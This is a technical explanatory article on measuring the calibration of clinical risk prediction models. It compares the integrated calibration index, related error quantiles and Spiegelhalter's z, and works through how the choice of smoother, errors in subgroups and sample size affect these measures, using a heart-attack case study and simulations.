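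The third common choice is a generalized additive model (GAM), which also fits a spline but penalizes bending, so the curve is straight unless the data support a bend. Sadatsafavi and colleagues compared the three in simulations where the predictions were the true risks, so the true ICI was 0. Averaged over samples of 250 to 4,000 people, the estimated ICI was 0.0245 with loess, 0.0230 with restricted cubic splines and 0.0184 with a GAM, so the choice of smoother alone changed the estimate by up to a quarter. All three estimates were above 0 because an estimated curve always deviates a little from the diagonal.

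### Probabilities or log odds

The analyst can smooth the outcomes against the predicted probability *p* or its log odds. The safer choice is the one that makes a calibrated model's curve a straight line, because every smoother described here can reproduce a straight line exactly.

Loess regresses the outcome itself on the prediction. If the model is calibrated, the event frequency at *p* is *p*, which is a straight line when *p* is on the horizontal axis. Loess therefore suits the probability scale. A spline inside a logistic regression models the log odds of the event, so it needs the log odds of the prediction on the other side too. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) has the formula, in which *s* is the smooth function:

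$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid p) = s(\text{logit}(p))$$

For a calibrated model, *s* is just the diagonal.

If the analyst puts the raw probability into a logistic spline, the spline has to reproduce the function logit(*p*), which is very steep near 0 and 1. The function rises by 0.70 between 0.01 and 0.02 but by only 0.04 between 0.50 and 0.51, and a spline with a few knots and straight tails can't follow it. In *Using restricted cubic splines to assess the calibration of clinical prediction models*, Rhodes (2022) found in simulations that this setup, then the default in the available R functions, made correctly specified models look miscalibrated, and that taking the log odds of the predictions first worked better.

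The opposite mixture, loess against the log odds, produces a smaller error. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used loess in a simulation to smooth true risks against the log odds of the predictions. The ICI stayed slightly above 0 even when the predictions were the true risks, because local quadratics can't follow the S-shaped logistic curve exactly. Smoothing log odds against log odds gave an ICI of exactly 0.

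Log odds, however, are undefined for predictions of 0 or 1. Austin and Steyerberg used raw probabilities in their splines because one of their models predicted a risk of exactly 0 for some patients. Using raw probabilities may partly explain why, in their simulations, splines usually gave the highest values for correctly specified models.

The choice of smoothing curve can noticeably change the ICI, as in a worked example from the documentation of the R package *pmcalibration*. The example uses 1,000 simulated people and a model that omits an interaction between its two predictors. A spline with five knots on the log-odds scale gives an ICI of 0.054, while `lowess` on the probability scale, as in `val.prob`, gives 0.044. E90 is 0.083 with the spline and 0.073 with `lowess`, and Emax is 0.138 and 0.145, respectively. The difference of 0.010 between the two ICIs is as large as many differences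 between models, so comparing models by ICI is fair only if the smoother is the same.

### Bootstrap intervals

The ICI's standard error has no simple formula, so analysts usually bootstrap the ICI. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, recompute the ICI, and repeat this many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

What to resample depends on whether the aim is to compare ways of building a model or to check an existing one. Austin and Steyerberg resampled both the development and validation data 2,000 times, each time refitting the model on the first sample and computing the measures on the second. Their interval therefore includes the uncertainty from developing the model on one particular set of patients, which is appropriate for comparing methods such as logistic regression and random forests. When a hospital checks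 a published model, the model is fixed and the hospital rarely has the development data. For this case, Rhodes, in *Package 'pmcalibration'*, offers a simpler procedure that resamples pairs of predictions and outcomes and re-estimates only the curve. For binary outcomes, the package can also simulate new curves from the estimated coefficients and their covariances instead of resampling.

For the *pmcalibration* example, the simulation-based intervals run from 0.035 to 0.076 for the ICI, from 0.031 to 0.079 for E50, from 0.060 to 0.134 for E90 and from 0.081 to 0.448 for Emax. The interval for Emax is so wide because a single person determines its value. Emax is 0.138, the difference between the lowest prediction in the sample, 0.006, and the fitted curve at that point, 0.144. The 95% interval for the curve there runs from 0.036 to 0.454.

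An interval for the ICI that excludes 0 does not show that the model is miscalibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that an average of absolute gaps is always positive, so an ordinary bootstrap interval never contains 0, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The interval also tends to be too high, because random error moves the curve off the diagonal in every resample and the absolute value counts an error in either direction as positive.

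They propose correcting each resample's ICI for this bias, using a method that can return exactly 0. If the corrected ICI is 0 in at least 2.5% of the resamples, the 95% interval starts at 0, and the data are compatible with calibration. They have not yet studied how often these intervals contain the true value.

An interval for the difference between two models' ICIs doesn't have this problem, because a difference can be positive or negative. Austin and Steyerberg regard comparing models as the main use of the ICI.

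### The heart-attack case study

Austin and Steyerberg tested the measures on models that predict death within 30 days of hospital admission for a heart attack. They developed four models on 9,298 patients admitted between April 1999 and March 2001 and validated them on 6,932 patients admitted between April 2004 and March 2005. All four used the same 33 patient characteristics. Two were logistic regressions, one with linear effects for the continuous characteristics and one with splines. The third was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the fourth used boosted regression trees, which are added one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

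In an earlier study of the same data, the logistic model with splines had the best AUROC, generalised R² and scaled Brier score. The calibration curves did not show which model was best calibrated. The random forest's curve looked different from the other three, but it was hard to judge by eye whether it was better or worse. The table gives the four measures from the loess curves, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

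| Measure | Logistic, linear | Logistic, splines | Random forest | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICI | 0.014 (0.008 to 0.024) | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.023) | 0.027 (0.020 to 0.036) | 0.021 (0.015 to 0.029) |
| E50 | 0.007 (0.003 to 0.014) | 0.006 (0.002 to 0.011) | 0.024 (0.007 to 0.032) | 0.019 (0.013 to 0.024) |
| E90 | 0.023 (0.009 to 0.065) | 0.024 (0.010 to 0.073) | 0.063 (0.046 to 0.098) | 0.039 (0.020 to 0.071) |
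| Emax | 0.238 (0.083 to 0.452) | 0.227 (0.076 to 0.437) | 0.066 (0.054 to 0.239) | 0.182 (0.066 to 0.384) |

The logistic models have the lowest ICI and the random forest has the highest, with an average error about twice theirs. However, the random forest has by far the lowest Emax, and the logistic models have the highest.

The results for patients with a predicted risk above 0.10 help to explain the reversal. The random forest was moderately wrong about most of these patients, with half of its gaps at 0.056 or more and none above 0.066. The linear logistic model was close for most of them, with a median gap of 0.012 and a 90th percentile of 0.060, but if the curve is right, it was far off for a few, with a largest gap of 0.238.

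The curve may be wrong for those few, since its height at the sparse end of the range depends on a handful of outcomes. The intervals for Emax are very wide, and every interval Austin and Steyerberg computed for the difference in Emax between models contained 0. So the Emax ranking may be due to chance.

The ICI ranking is better supported, though not for every pair. The linear logistic model's ICI was lower than the random forest's by 0.013 (0.007 to 0.019), and the spline model's was lower by 0.014 (0.006 to 0.020). The two logistic models' ICIs were lower than the boosted trees' by 0.007 and 0.008, but the lower limits of both intervals are 0 to three decimal places. Austin and Steyerberg conclude that both logistic models were better calibrated than both tree-based ones. For the boosted trees, the ICI evidence is borderline, but the intervals for the differences in E50 exclude 0.

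They also repeated the calculation with `lowess` and with a logistic spline on the raw probabilities, using three or four knots.

| Measure and smoother | Logistic, linear | Logistic, splines | Random forest | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICI, loess | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| ICI, `lowess` | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| ICI, spline | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
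| Emax, loess | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.066 | 0.182 |
| Emax, `lowess` | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.061 | 0.142 |
| Emax, spline | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.063 | 0.209 |

Changing the smoother changed no model's ICI by more than 0.003. The spline curve reversed the order of the two logistic models, but their ICIs were too close to rank. Switching from one local smoother to another lowered Emax for the linear logistic model from 0.238 to 0.158. The smoother affected the ICI much less here, with nearly 7,000 patients, than in the *pmcalibration* example with 1,000.

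An average over all patients can hide differences in calibration between those at low and high risk, so Austin and Steyerberg also computed the ICI within three strata of predicted risk. They describe the cut-offs as subjective.

| Predicted risk | Logistic, linear | Logistic, splines | Random forest | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 or less | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
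| Above 0.05, up to 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Above 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

The random forest was as well calibrated as the logistic models for low-risk patients, but its calibration was worse above a predicted risk of 0.05. The boosted trees' errors were largest, relative to predicted risk, among low-risk patients. Their median gap in that stratum was 0.020, and since no prediction there exceeds 0.05, a typical gap was at least 40% of the predicted risk. Their lowest prediction was 0.023, compared with 0.001 for the logistic models, so they probably overestimated the risk of the safest patients. For deciding who can go home early, this row matters more than the overall ICI.

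Austin and Steyerberg also ran the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected events in groups of predicted risk. The p-values were 0.0035 for the linear logistic model, 0.0043 for the logistic model with splines, and below 0.0001 for the random forest and the boosted trees. The test rejects all four models at the 5% level, even though the logistic models' predictions were off by only 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points on average.

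### Survival and competing risks

The same approach works when the outcome is an event within a given time, such as death within five years. People who leave the study early may then have no 0 or 1 to smooth, so Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, fit a survival model whose only predictor is log(−log(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability. The height of the calibration curve is this model's probability of the event by the chosen time. The ICI, E50 and E90 are then computed as before, separately for each time. For one Cox regression model (the standard survival model in medicine) in heart-failure patients, the ICI was 0.030 for death within one year and 0.065 for death within five.

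Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022) extended this to outcomes that another event can prevent, as when a patient dies of cancer and so can't die of heart disease, in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for competing risk models*. They replaced the Cox model with a Fine-Gray model, which estimates the incidence of one kind of event in the presence of others. They also used the ICI to tune a random forest. Using cross-validation on the development sample, they chose an average of 150 cases in each final branch of a tree instead of the default 15, which substantially improved calibration in the validation sample.

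## Which errors each measure detects and which it misses

The ICI averages the absolute gaps between predictions and event frequencies, while the numerator of z sums signed gaps, each multiplied by 1 − 2*p*. This difference explains most of the errors each measure misses.

### How errors cancel in z

If person *i* has true risk *q* and prediction *p*, the expected numerator of z is

$$E(\text{numerator}) = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)(1 - 2p_i)$$

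The denominator depends only on the predictions. When this sum is 0, z is therefore centred on 0 however large the individual errors are.

Spiegelhalter's z weights each error by 1 − 2p, where p is the predicted risk, so errors at a prediction of 0.5 add nothing to the sum. If a model predicts a risk of 0.5 for each of 1,000 people and 900 of them have the event, the numerator and standard deviation of z are both 0, so z is undefined. The ICI is 0.40.

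Spiegelhalter's z-statistic gives errors at predictions near 0.5 little weight, but only relative to other predictions in the sample, because the weights also appear in the denominator. Suppose 500 people have a prediction of 0.45 and 55% of them have the event. For them alone, z is 4.5. Adding 500 perfectly calibrated people with a prediction of 0.05 leaves the numerator unchanged but raises its variance from 1.2 to 20.5, so z falls to 1.1. The ICI for the whole sample is 0.05. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026), a paper on logistic regression when data are sparse, presents the heavier weight near 0 and 1 as an advantage, arguing that calibration matters most there. Where calibration matters most depends on the decision, and for a treatment threshold of 0.5, the errors at 0.45 are the ones that matter.

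Errors can also cancel in Spiegelhalter's z. Suppose 500 people have a prediction of 0.2 and 30% have the event, and another 500 have a prediction of 0.8 and 90% have the event. Every prediction is 10 percentage points too low, and 600 events occur when 500 were expected. The first group adds 50 × 0.6 = 30 to the numerator and the second adds 50 × (−0.6) = −30, so z is exactly 0. The observed and expected Brier scores are both 0.16, but the ICI is 0.10. Computing z separately for predictions below and above 0.5 would give 5.6 and −5.6, both clearly significant.

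Predictions need not lie on both sides of 0.5 for this to happen. Suppose 500 people at 0.10 have 60 events instead of the expected 50, and 500 people at 0.30 have 130 instead of 150. The contributions are 10 × 0.8 = 8 and −20 × 0.4 = −8, and z is again 0, with an ICI of 0.03. The calibration slope is 0.70, a sign of overfitting, and the calibration intercept is about −0.07. The numerator can be rewritten to show why they offset each other:

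$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i) = \sum_i (y_i-p_i) - 2\sum_i p_i(y_i-p_i)$$

The first sum is observed minus expected events, −10 here. The second measures whether the errors depend on the size of the prediction. Multiplied by −2, it contributes +10, which cancels the first. A model for an uncommon disease can therefore make predictions that are too high on average and too extreme, and still get a z near 0.

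Choosing another common scoring rule would not help. Lai and colleagues show that a test of this kind can use any score *L(y, p)*, with *L*(1, *p*) − *L*(0, *p*) as the weight. The weight is 1 − 2*p* for the Brier score and minus the log odds of *p* for the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed outcome. The logarithmic score's weight is also 0 at 0.5 and takes equal and opposite values at 0.2 and 0.8, so the example with 600 events would again give 0. The same is true of every score that treats events and non-events symmetrically.

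Spiegelhalter's z-statistic readily detects predictions that are consistently too far from 0.5, or consistently too close to it, because all the contributions to the statistic then have the same sign.

### What the ICI leaves out

Absolute values keep errors at different predictions from cancelling out, but they also remove each error's direction. The table shows four sets of outcomes for the same 1,000 predictions, half of them 0.2 and half 0.8.

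| Event frequency at 0.2 | Event frequency at 0.8 | Observed events (500 expected) | z | ICI | Intercept | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 600 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 400 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.62 | 1.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 500 | 7.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 500 | −7.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.58 |

The ICI is 0.10 in every row, although the predictions are too low in the first, too high in the second, overconfident in the third and underconfident in the fourth. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 0.25 or more, people with a predicted risk of 0.2 go untreated. In the first and third rows, this is a mistake for 500 people, whose true risk is 0.30. In the other two rows, every treatment decision is correct.

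Comparing the ICI with the overall gap between event frequency and average prediction partly shows whether predictions are too high or too low. If the two are the same size, all the errors are in the same direction. For the 1,000 people in the running example, halving the predictions made every prediction too low, and both figures were 0.137. With the original predictions, the overall gap is 0.007 and the ICI is 0.013, so some predictions are too low and others too high.

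Because the ICI is an average, it also doesn't show where the errors are. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, developed a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on only 500 patients, to make miscalibration likely, and validated it on 23,034 others, of whom 6.8% died. On average, the model underestimated risk by 0.004 for patients with a predicted risk below 0.232 and overestimated it by 0.086 for those above. The errors nearly offset each other in the total number of deaths, and a test of the total gave a p-value of 0.49. If the calibration curve crosses the diagonal only once, these figures imply that about 6% of the patients were above 0.232 and that the ICI was only about 0.009, which would suggest a good model despite the large errors for the patients at highest risk.

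Austin and Steyerberg acknowledge that two models may have the same ICI while one is better calibrated for low-risk patients and the other for high-risk patients. They address this by computing the ICI within a range of predicted risk, as they did for the heart-attack models. In the validation by Sadatsafavi and Petkau, an ICI restricted to predictions above 0.232 would be about 0.086. Austin and Steyerberg would still report the ICI over the whole range in most cases, much as the AUROC covers all thresholds, and restrict it when one group matters more. A range around the treatment threshold is a natural choice, provided the analyst fixes it before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick the range that makes the model look best calibrated.

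### The intercept, the slope and the curve

The calibration intercept and slope distinguish the four rows of the table and detect both of the cancelling cases. But they describe only a straight line on the log-odds scale. Suppose 250 people have a prediction of 0.2, 500 have 0.5 and 250 have 0.8, and the event frequencies in these groups are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The observed and expected numbers of events are both 500, the intercept is 0, the slope is 1 and z is 0. The ICI is 0.10, because every prediction is off by 10 percentage points.

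Harrell's unreliability index has the same limitation, as Ebrahim and El-Kotory point out. It jointly tests whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so it has no power against purely curved errors. The GiViTI calibration test replaces the straight line with a polynomial in the log odds of the prediction and tests whether the resulting curve is the diagonal. The accompanying confidence belt around the curve shows at which predicted risks the model's predictions are too high or too low.

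A plotted calibration curve shows the direction and location of errors, which the ICI leaves out when it summarises the curve as an average. However, readers can easily give too much weight to ranges of predicted risk that contain few people. Austin and Steyerberg suggest drawing the distribution of the predictions on or below the plot and adding confidence bands.

The test by Sadatsafavi and Petkau needs no smoothing. It sorts people by predicted risk and adds up the gaps *y* − *p* one person at a time. The running total rises where predictions are too low and falls where they are too high. After division by the square root of Σ*p*(1 − *p*), it behaves like a standard random walk if the model is calibrated. The test uses two features of the path:

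- its final value, which compares total observed and expected events;
- its greatest distance from the straight line that joins its start and end, which reflects errors that offset each other in the total.

The two statistics are independent under calibration in large samples, so their p-values can be combined with Fisher's method. For the model developed on 500 patients, the first p-value was 0.49, and the second and the combined p-values were both below 0.001. A model of the same form developed on all 17,796 patients in the development sample had a combined p-value of 0.27. Unlike z, the combined test will detect any departure from moderate calibration if the sample is large enough. Like any test, it does not replace an estimate of how large the departure is.

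### Weighting z by treatment thresholds

Another remedy is the version of z by Zhu and colleagues whose weights depend on the plausible treatment thresholds. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of those thresholds and μ is their mean, the weighted statistic is

$$z_w = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,(1-F(p_i)-\mu)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(1-F(p_i)-\mu)^2}}$$

The new weight comes from a weighted Brier score, which averages the loss from wrong treatment decisions over the plausible thresholds. The weight is a person's loss if the event happens minus their loss if it does not, just as 1 − 2*p* is that difference for squared errors. If the thresholds are uniformly distributed, the weight is (1 − 2*p*)/2, and the factor of one half cancels to leave the ordinary z.

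Zhu and colleagues tested the weighted Brier score in a simulation of a million people, half of whom had the event. They altered the true risks to make one model overconfident only above 0.5 and another overconfident only below 0.5. The ordinary Brier score was the same for both. Because the simulation is symmetric, the true ICI and the expected value of z's numerator are also the same, so neither measure would distinguish the models. When the weighted score gave low thresholds more weight, its miscalibration component was 0.0009 for the first model and 0.0158 for the second, whose errors lie where that weighting places most decisions.

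A prostate cancer biopsy example with partly simulated data gave a similar result. One model had an AUROC of 0.78 but overestimated risk, with 27% fewer cancers than it predicted. The other was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.76. The weighted score was clearly better for the calibrated model, whereas the confidence interval for the difference in ordinary Brier scores included 0.

These results are about the score. Zhu and colleagues derive the weighted z but do not apply it to any data, and it has a weakness that the score lacks. With the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, the weight is 0.24 at a prediction of 0.2 and −0.20 at 0.8. Errors at 0.8 therefore count almost as much as errors at 0.2, with the opposite sign, although only about one threshold in 50,000 drawn from this distribution exceeds 0.8. Errors on either side of 0.30, where the weight changes sign, can still cancel.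 For the 1,000 people with 600 events, the weighted z is 0.65, which is still far from significant.

The miscalibration component of the weighted score, by contrast, counts an error only to the extent that plausible thresholds lie between the prediction and the true event frequency, because those are the thresholds at which the error changes someone's treatment. In the same example, the error from 0.2 to 0.3 counts and the error from 0.8 to 0.9 adds almost nothing. This component is the better choice for an analyst who cares about a range of thresholds, but like the ICI, it requires an estimate of the calibration curve.

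### Errors in subgroups with the same prediction

Both z and the ICI assess moderate calibration, so neither detects errors that cancel among people with the same prediction. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women.

| Group | Prediction | People | True risk | Expected events | Events at true risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
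| Men | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Women | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | 32 | 36 |
| Men | 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Women | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |

Of the 50 people with a prediction of 0.8, 40 have the event, as do 10 of the 50 with a prediction of 0.2. The model is moderately calibrated, and both z and the ICI are 0. However, it predicts twice as many events among men as occur, and too few among women.

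Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 0.5. They would treat ten men whose true risk is 0.4, but not ten women whose true risk is 0.6. In the population as a whole, using the model is better than treating everybody or nobody. Among men, though, it would be better to treat nobody, and among women it would be better to treat everybody.

Computing z separately for men and women does not reveal the problem, because the contributions to its numerator cancel within each sex. For the men, they are −4 × (−0.6) = 2.4 at a predicted risk of 0.8 and −4 × 0.6 = −2.4 at 0.2. The ICI, which is 0.16 in each sex, does reveal it. Comparing observed and expected events for each sex would also reveal it, since the men have 8 events against 16 expected.

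The average distance between each person's prediction and their own true risk is 0.16 here, although the true ICI is 0. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* reports this kind of individual error beside the true ICI, which is possible because its patients were simulated with known risks. *Beyond calibration* (2022), a study of neural networks, uses the term "grouping loss" for the part of a score that comes from giving the same probability to people with different true risks. In the example, the grouping loss measured by squared error is 0.04, the difference between the model's expected Brier score of 0.16 and the 0.12 expected from predicting everyone's true risk. The Brier score therefore counts this loss as poorer discrimination, and its calibration component stays at 0.

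The true risks are unknown in real data, so the analyst has to look for subgroups in which predictions and outcomes disagree. Ebrahim and El-Kotory show that tests can easily miss such errors. They modelled low birth weight in 188 births and left out two interactions, between the mother's weight and her age and between her weight and smoking. Omitting an interaction gives some mothers with different risks the same prediction. Spiegelhalter's test gave a p-value of 0.87, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test 0.26 and the GiViTI test 0.59. Only two tests rejected the model, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.013. Both grouped mothers with identical predictor values rather than mothers with similar predictions, which was possible because 17 combinations of values occurred two or three times.

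The model's smoothed calibration curve also moved above and below the diagonal, which Ebrahim and El-Kotory interpret as a sign of the missing interactions. That evidence is weaker, because a curve based on 188 births will deviate from the diagonal by chance. The high p-value for z is also unsurprising, since they computed it on the same births used to fit the model.

The simplest remedy is to compute the ICI, the intercept and the slope within subgroups chosen in advance, such as men and women. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that the upward bias of the ICI is larger in small groups, so comparing raw ICIs between groups can make a model look unfair to a minority only because the sample contains few of its members.

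A list of subgroups chosen in advance can also omit the one that matters. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, describes this limitation in an influential method by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that requires calibration within each listed subgroup. The paper instead uses a test based on cumulative sums, which searches all the subgroups that appear in the data. This test needs fewer people than list-based methods, which typically need tens or hundreds of thousands for their statistical guarantees.

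*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses decision trees to split patients into subgroups according to how far predicted and observed risk differ. It applied them to mortality models that had AUROCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and were generally well calibrated overall, then checked whether the differences reappeared in separate data. Requiring at least 50 patients per subgroup was a practical compromise between stable results and keeping enough subgroups. Even with 50 patients, if the true risk is 0.10, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The check on separate data is essential because a search through many subgroups will pick out the largest chance deviations.

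## How sample size changes each measure

Chance deviations shrink as a sample grows. If a model is miscalibrated, z usually moves further from 0 with more data. The ICI tends to be too high in small samples and to fall towards its true value as the sample grows.

### How z grows

Suppose the event frequencies in the running example, 0.06, 0.22, 0.50 and 0.77, are the true risks in the four groups. If the sample grows from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the average gap between observed and expected events grows tenfold in every group, so the average numerator of z rises from 9 to 90. The numerator's variance also grows tenfold, from 38.43 to 384.3, but the denominator of z is the square root of that variance, which rises only from 6.20 to 19.6. The average z therefore rises from 1.45 to 4.59, while the true ICI is 0.013 at both sizes.

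For any fixed pattern of miscalibration, the average z is a constant times √*n*. The constant is about 0.046 for this model and would be 0 if the errors canceled. Across samples, z has a standard deviation of about 1, so the test rejects this model in about 32% of samples of 1,000 people and in more than 99% of samples of 10,000. The chance of rejection reaches 80% at about 3,900 people.

Spiegelhalter's test can easily miss poor calibration in a small sample. The previous section's overconfident model predicts 0.2 for half the people and 0.8 for the other half, when the true risks are 0.3 and 0.7. Its z was 7.9 with 1,000 people, but with 50 people z averages 1.8, and the test fails to reject the hypothesis of good calibration in 57% of samples.

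A very large study can reject a model whose errors hardly matter. If a model gives everyone a risk of 0.200 and the true risk is 0.201, z averages 2.5 in a sample of a million people, and the test rejects the model about 70% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* makes the general point that a big enough sample will always lead to rejection, because real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly.

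Therefore, z-values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. Dividing each by √*n* makes them roughly comparable. For example, 1.45 with 1,000 people and 4.59 with 10,000 both become 0.046. The result still cannot replace the ICI, because errors cancel in it just as they do in z.

### Why the ICI is too high in small samples

The observed event frequency in a sample almost never equals the true risk exactly, and the ICI counts the gap as positive in either direction. Suppose *n* people have a true risk of *p* and the model predicts *p* for all of them. The observed frequency then varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so the average gap is

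$$E\,|\text{gap}| \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ICI above zero on average, because the observed event rate differs from the true risk by chance. If everyone has a risk of 0.2, this average is about 0.032 with 100 people and 0.010 with 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many people.

The next table applies this to the running example, using the group frequencies as the calibration curve. It compares the model whose true ICI is 0.013 with one whose four predictions are exactly right.

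| People | Average z, true ICI 0.013 | Average estimated ICI, true ICI 0.013 | Average estimated ICI, true ICI 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 4.59 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 14.5 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 people, the two models' estimated ICIs are hard to tell apart. The estimate from the original 1,000 people, 0.013, is below the 0.018 that a perfectly calibrated model would average, so it is no evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 people, the same estimate would be more than twice a perfectly calibrated model's average.

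Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this effect folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the estimate's distribution onto the positive half. If the true error at some prediction is *e* (taken as positive) and the estimated curve has a standard error of σ there, the average absolute gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/(2\sigma^2)} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

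where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the true error is 0, only the floor of 0.8σ remains. If it equals σ, the average gap is 1.17σ, and if it is 2σ, the average gap is 2.02σ, so almost no bias is left. Folding therefore matters most for good models and small samples.

They showed the effect on real data by holding the models fixed and changing only the size of the validation sample. The data came from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments with 40,830 patients, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and a second model of the same form to 500 of those patients, then estimated the ICI in samples of the remaining 32,000. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. The corrected values come from Global Inversion, a method explained below.

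| Validation patients | ICI, model from 8,830 | Corrected | ICI, model from 500 | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The better model's ICI fell by two thirds as the sample grew, although the model did not change. With 500 patients, its ICI was 0.0130, barely above the floor of 0.0120. The worse model's ICI was 3.6 times as high as the better one's with 32,000 patients but only 1.5 times as high with 500, so a small validation sample hides much of the difference between a good and a bad model.

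### How the smoother changes the floor

The ICI's floor also depends on how flexible the calibration curve is. Suppose 1,000 people all have a true and predicted risk of 0.2, and the analyst estimates the curve by splitting them at random into equal groups. One group gives a floor of 0.010, ten groups give 0.032 and a hundred give about 0.10. If every person is a group of one, the average gap is 0.32, because the prediction is off by 0.8 for the fifth of people who have the event and by 0.2 for the rest.

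A smooth curve behaves much like a set of groups, with the number of coefficients in place of the number of groups. A curve with *k* coefficients has a floor of very roughly 0.8√(*kp*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A straight calibration line has two coefficients, and a restricted cubic spline with five knots has five. Loess with its default settings is about as flexible as a curve with four or five coefficients. A GAM's penalty on bending reduces its effective number of coefficients, which is why it had the lowest floor of the three smoothers that Sadatsafavi and colleagues compared.

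A stiff calibration curve gives a perfectly calibrated model a low ICI, but it can miss real errors, as a straight line misses curved ones. The GAM seems a reasonable compromise when the true curve is smooth. For the miscalibrated models in the same simulations, its average bias was 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 for loess and 0.0107 for splines. Smoothing also adds a small error, from 0.0008 to 0.0041 for the perfect model in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*.

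### Austin and Steyerberg's simulations

Austin and Steyerberg studied the effect of sample size in two sets of simulations. In the first, the log odds of the event depended on one predictor and its square, and in the second, on two predictors and their interaction. They varied the coefficient of the squared term or the interaction from 0.1 to 1 in ten steps. For each coefficient, they drew a development sample and a validation sample of the same size (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 people), then fitted a correct model and one that left out the extra term. They computed the ICI, E50, E90 and Emax in the validation sample with `loess`, `lowess` and a logistic spline, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

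When the model was correct, all four measures fell towards zero as the samples grew. Emax fell the most, probably because it often depends on a part of the curve with few observations, where more data helps most. When the model left out the extra term, all four measures rose with the size of that term's coefficient.

In Austin and Steyerberg's results, the fall in ICI for the correct models overstates the effect of validation sample size, because the development sample grew too. A model fitted to 1,000 people can have the right form, but its coefficients are imprecise, so its predictions are slightly wrong. Sadatsafavi and colleagues adapted the design to keep the development sample at 1,000 while the validation sample grew from 250 to 4,000. Where the extra term had a true coefficient of 0, the fitted models had the right form, but their true ICIs still averaged 0.015 in the quadratic design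 and 0.014 in the interaction design. Some of the ICI that Austin and Steyerberg found at 1,000 people is therefore real miscalibration, and some of the fall by 5,000 comes from better-fitted models.

### Correcting the bias

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two kinds of correction, which need only the height of the calibration curve and its standard error at each person's prediction. The plug-in method treats the estimated gap as the true one, calculates how much taking the absolute value would add to it on average, and subtracts that amount. It corrects too little when the true gap is small, because the estimated gap is too large on average and the formula therefore gives too small a bias.

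The inversion method replaces each estimated gap with the true gap that would produce that estimate on average. If the estimated gap is below the floor, no such value exists and the corrected gap is 0. Global Inversion makes one correction for the whole curve. It multiplies all the gaps by a single factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that the shrunken gaps, after folding, would give the observed ICI on average.

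For 1,000 people, Global Inversion gives a corrected ICI of 0, because the uncorrected ICI of 0.013 is below the floor. For 10,000 people with the same event frequencies, the corrected ICI would be about 0.011. With only 1,000 people, a corrected ICI of 0 is weak evidence of calibration, since a model with a true ICI of 0.013 would often get the same result.

In the simulations, Global Inversion removed the most bias when bias was large. For perfect models smoothed with loess, it cut the average ICI from 0.0245 to 0.0083, while the other three versions left it between 0.0139 and 0.0180. It was also the only version that substantially reduced E90, from 0.0462 to 0.0150.

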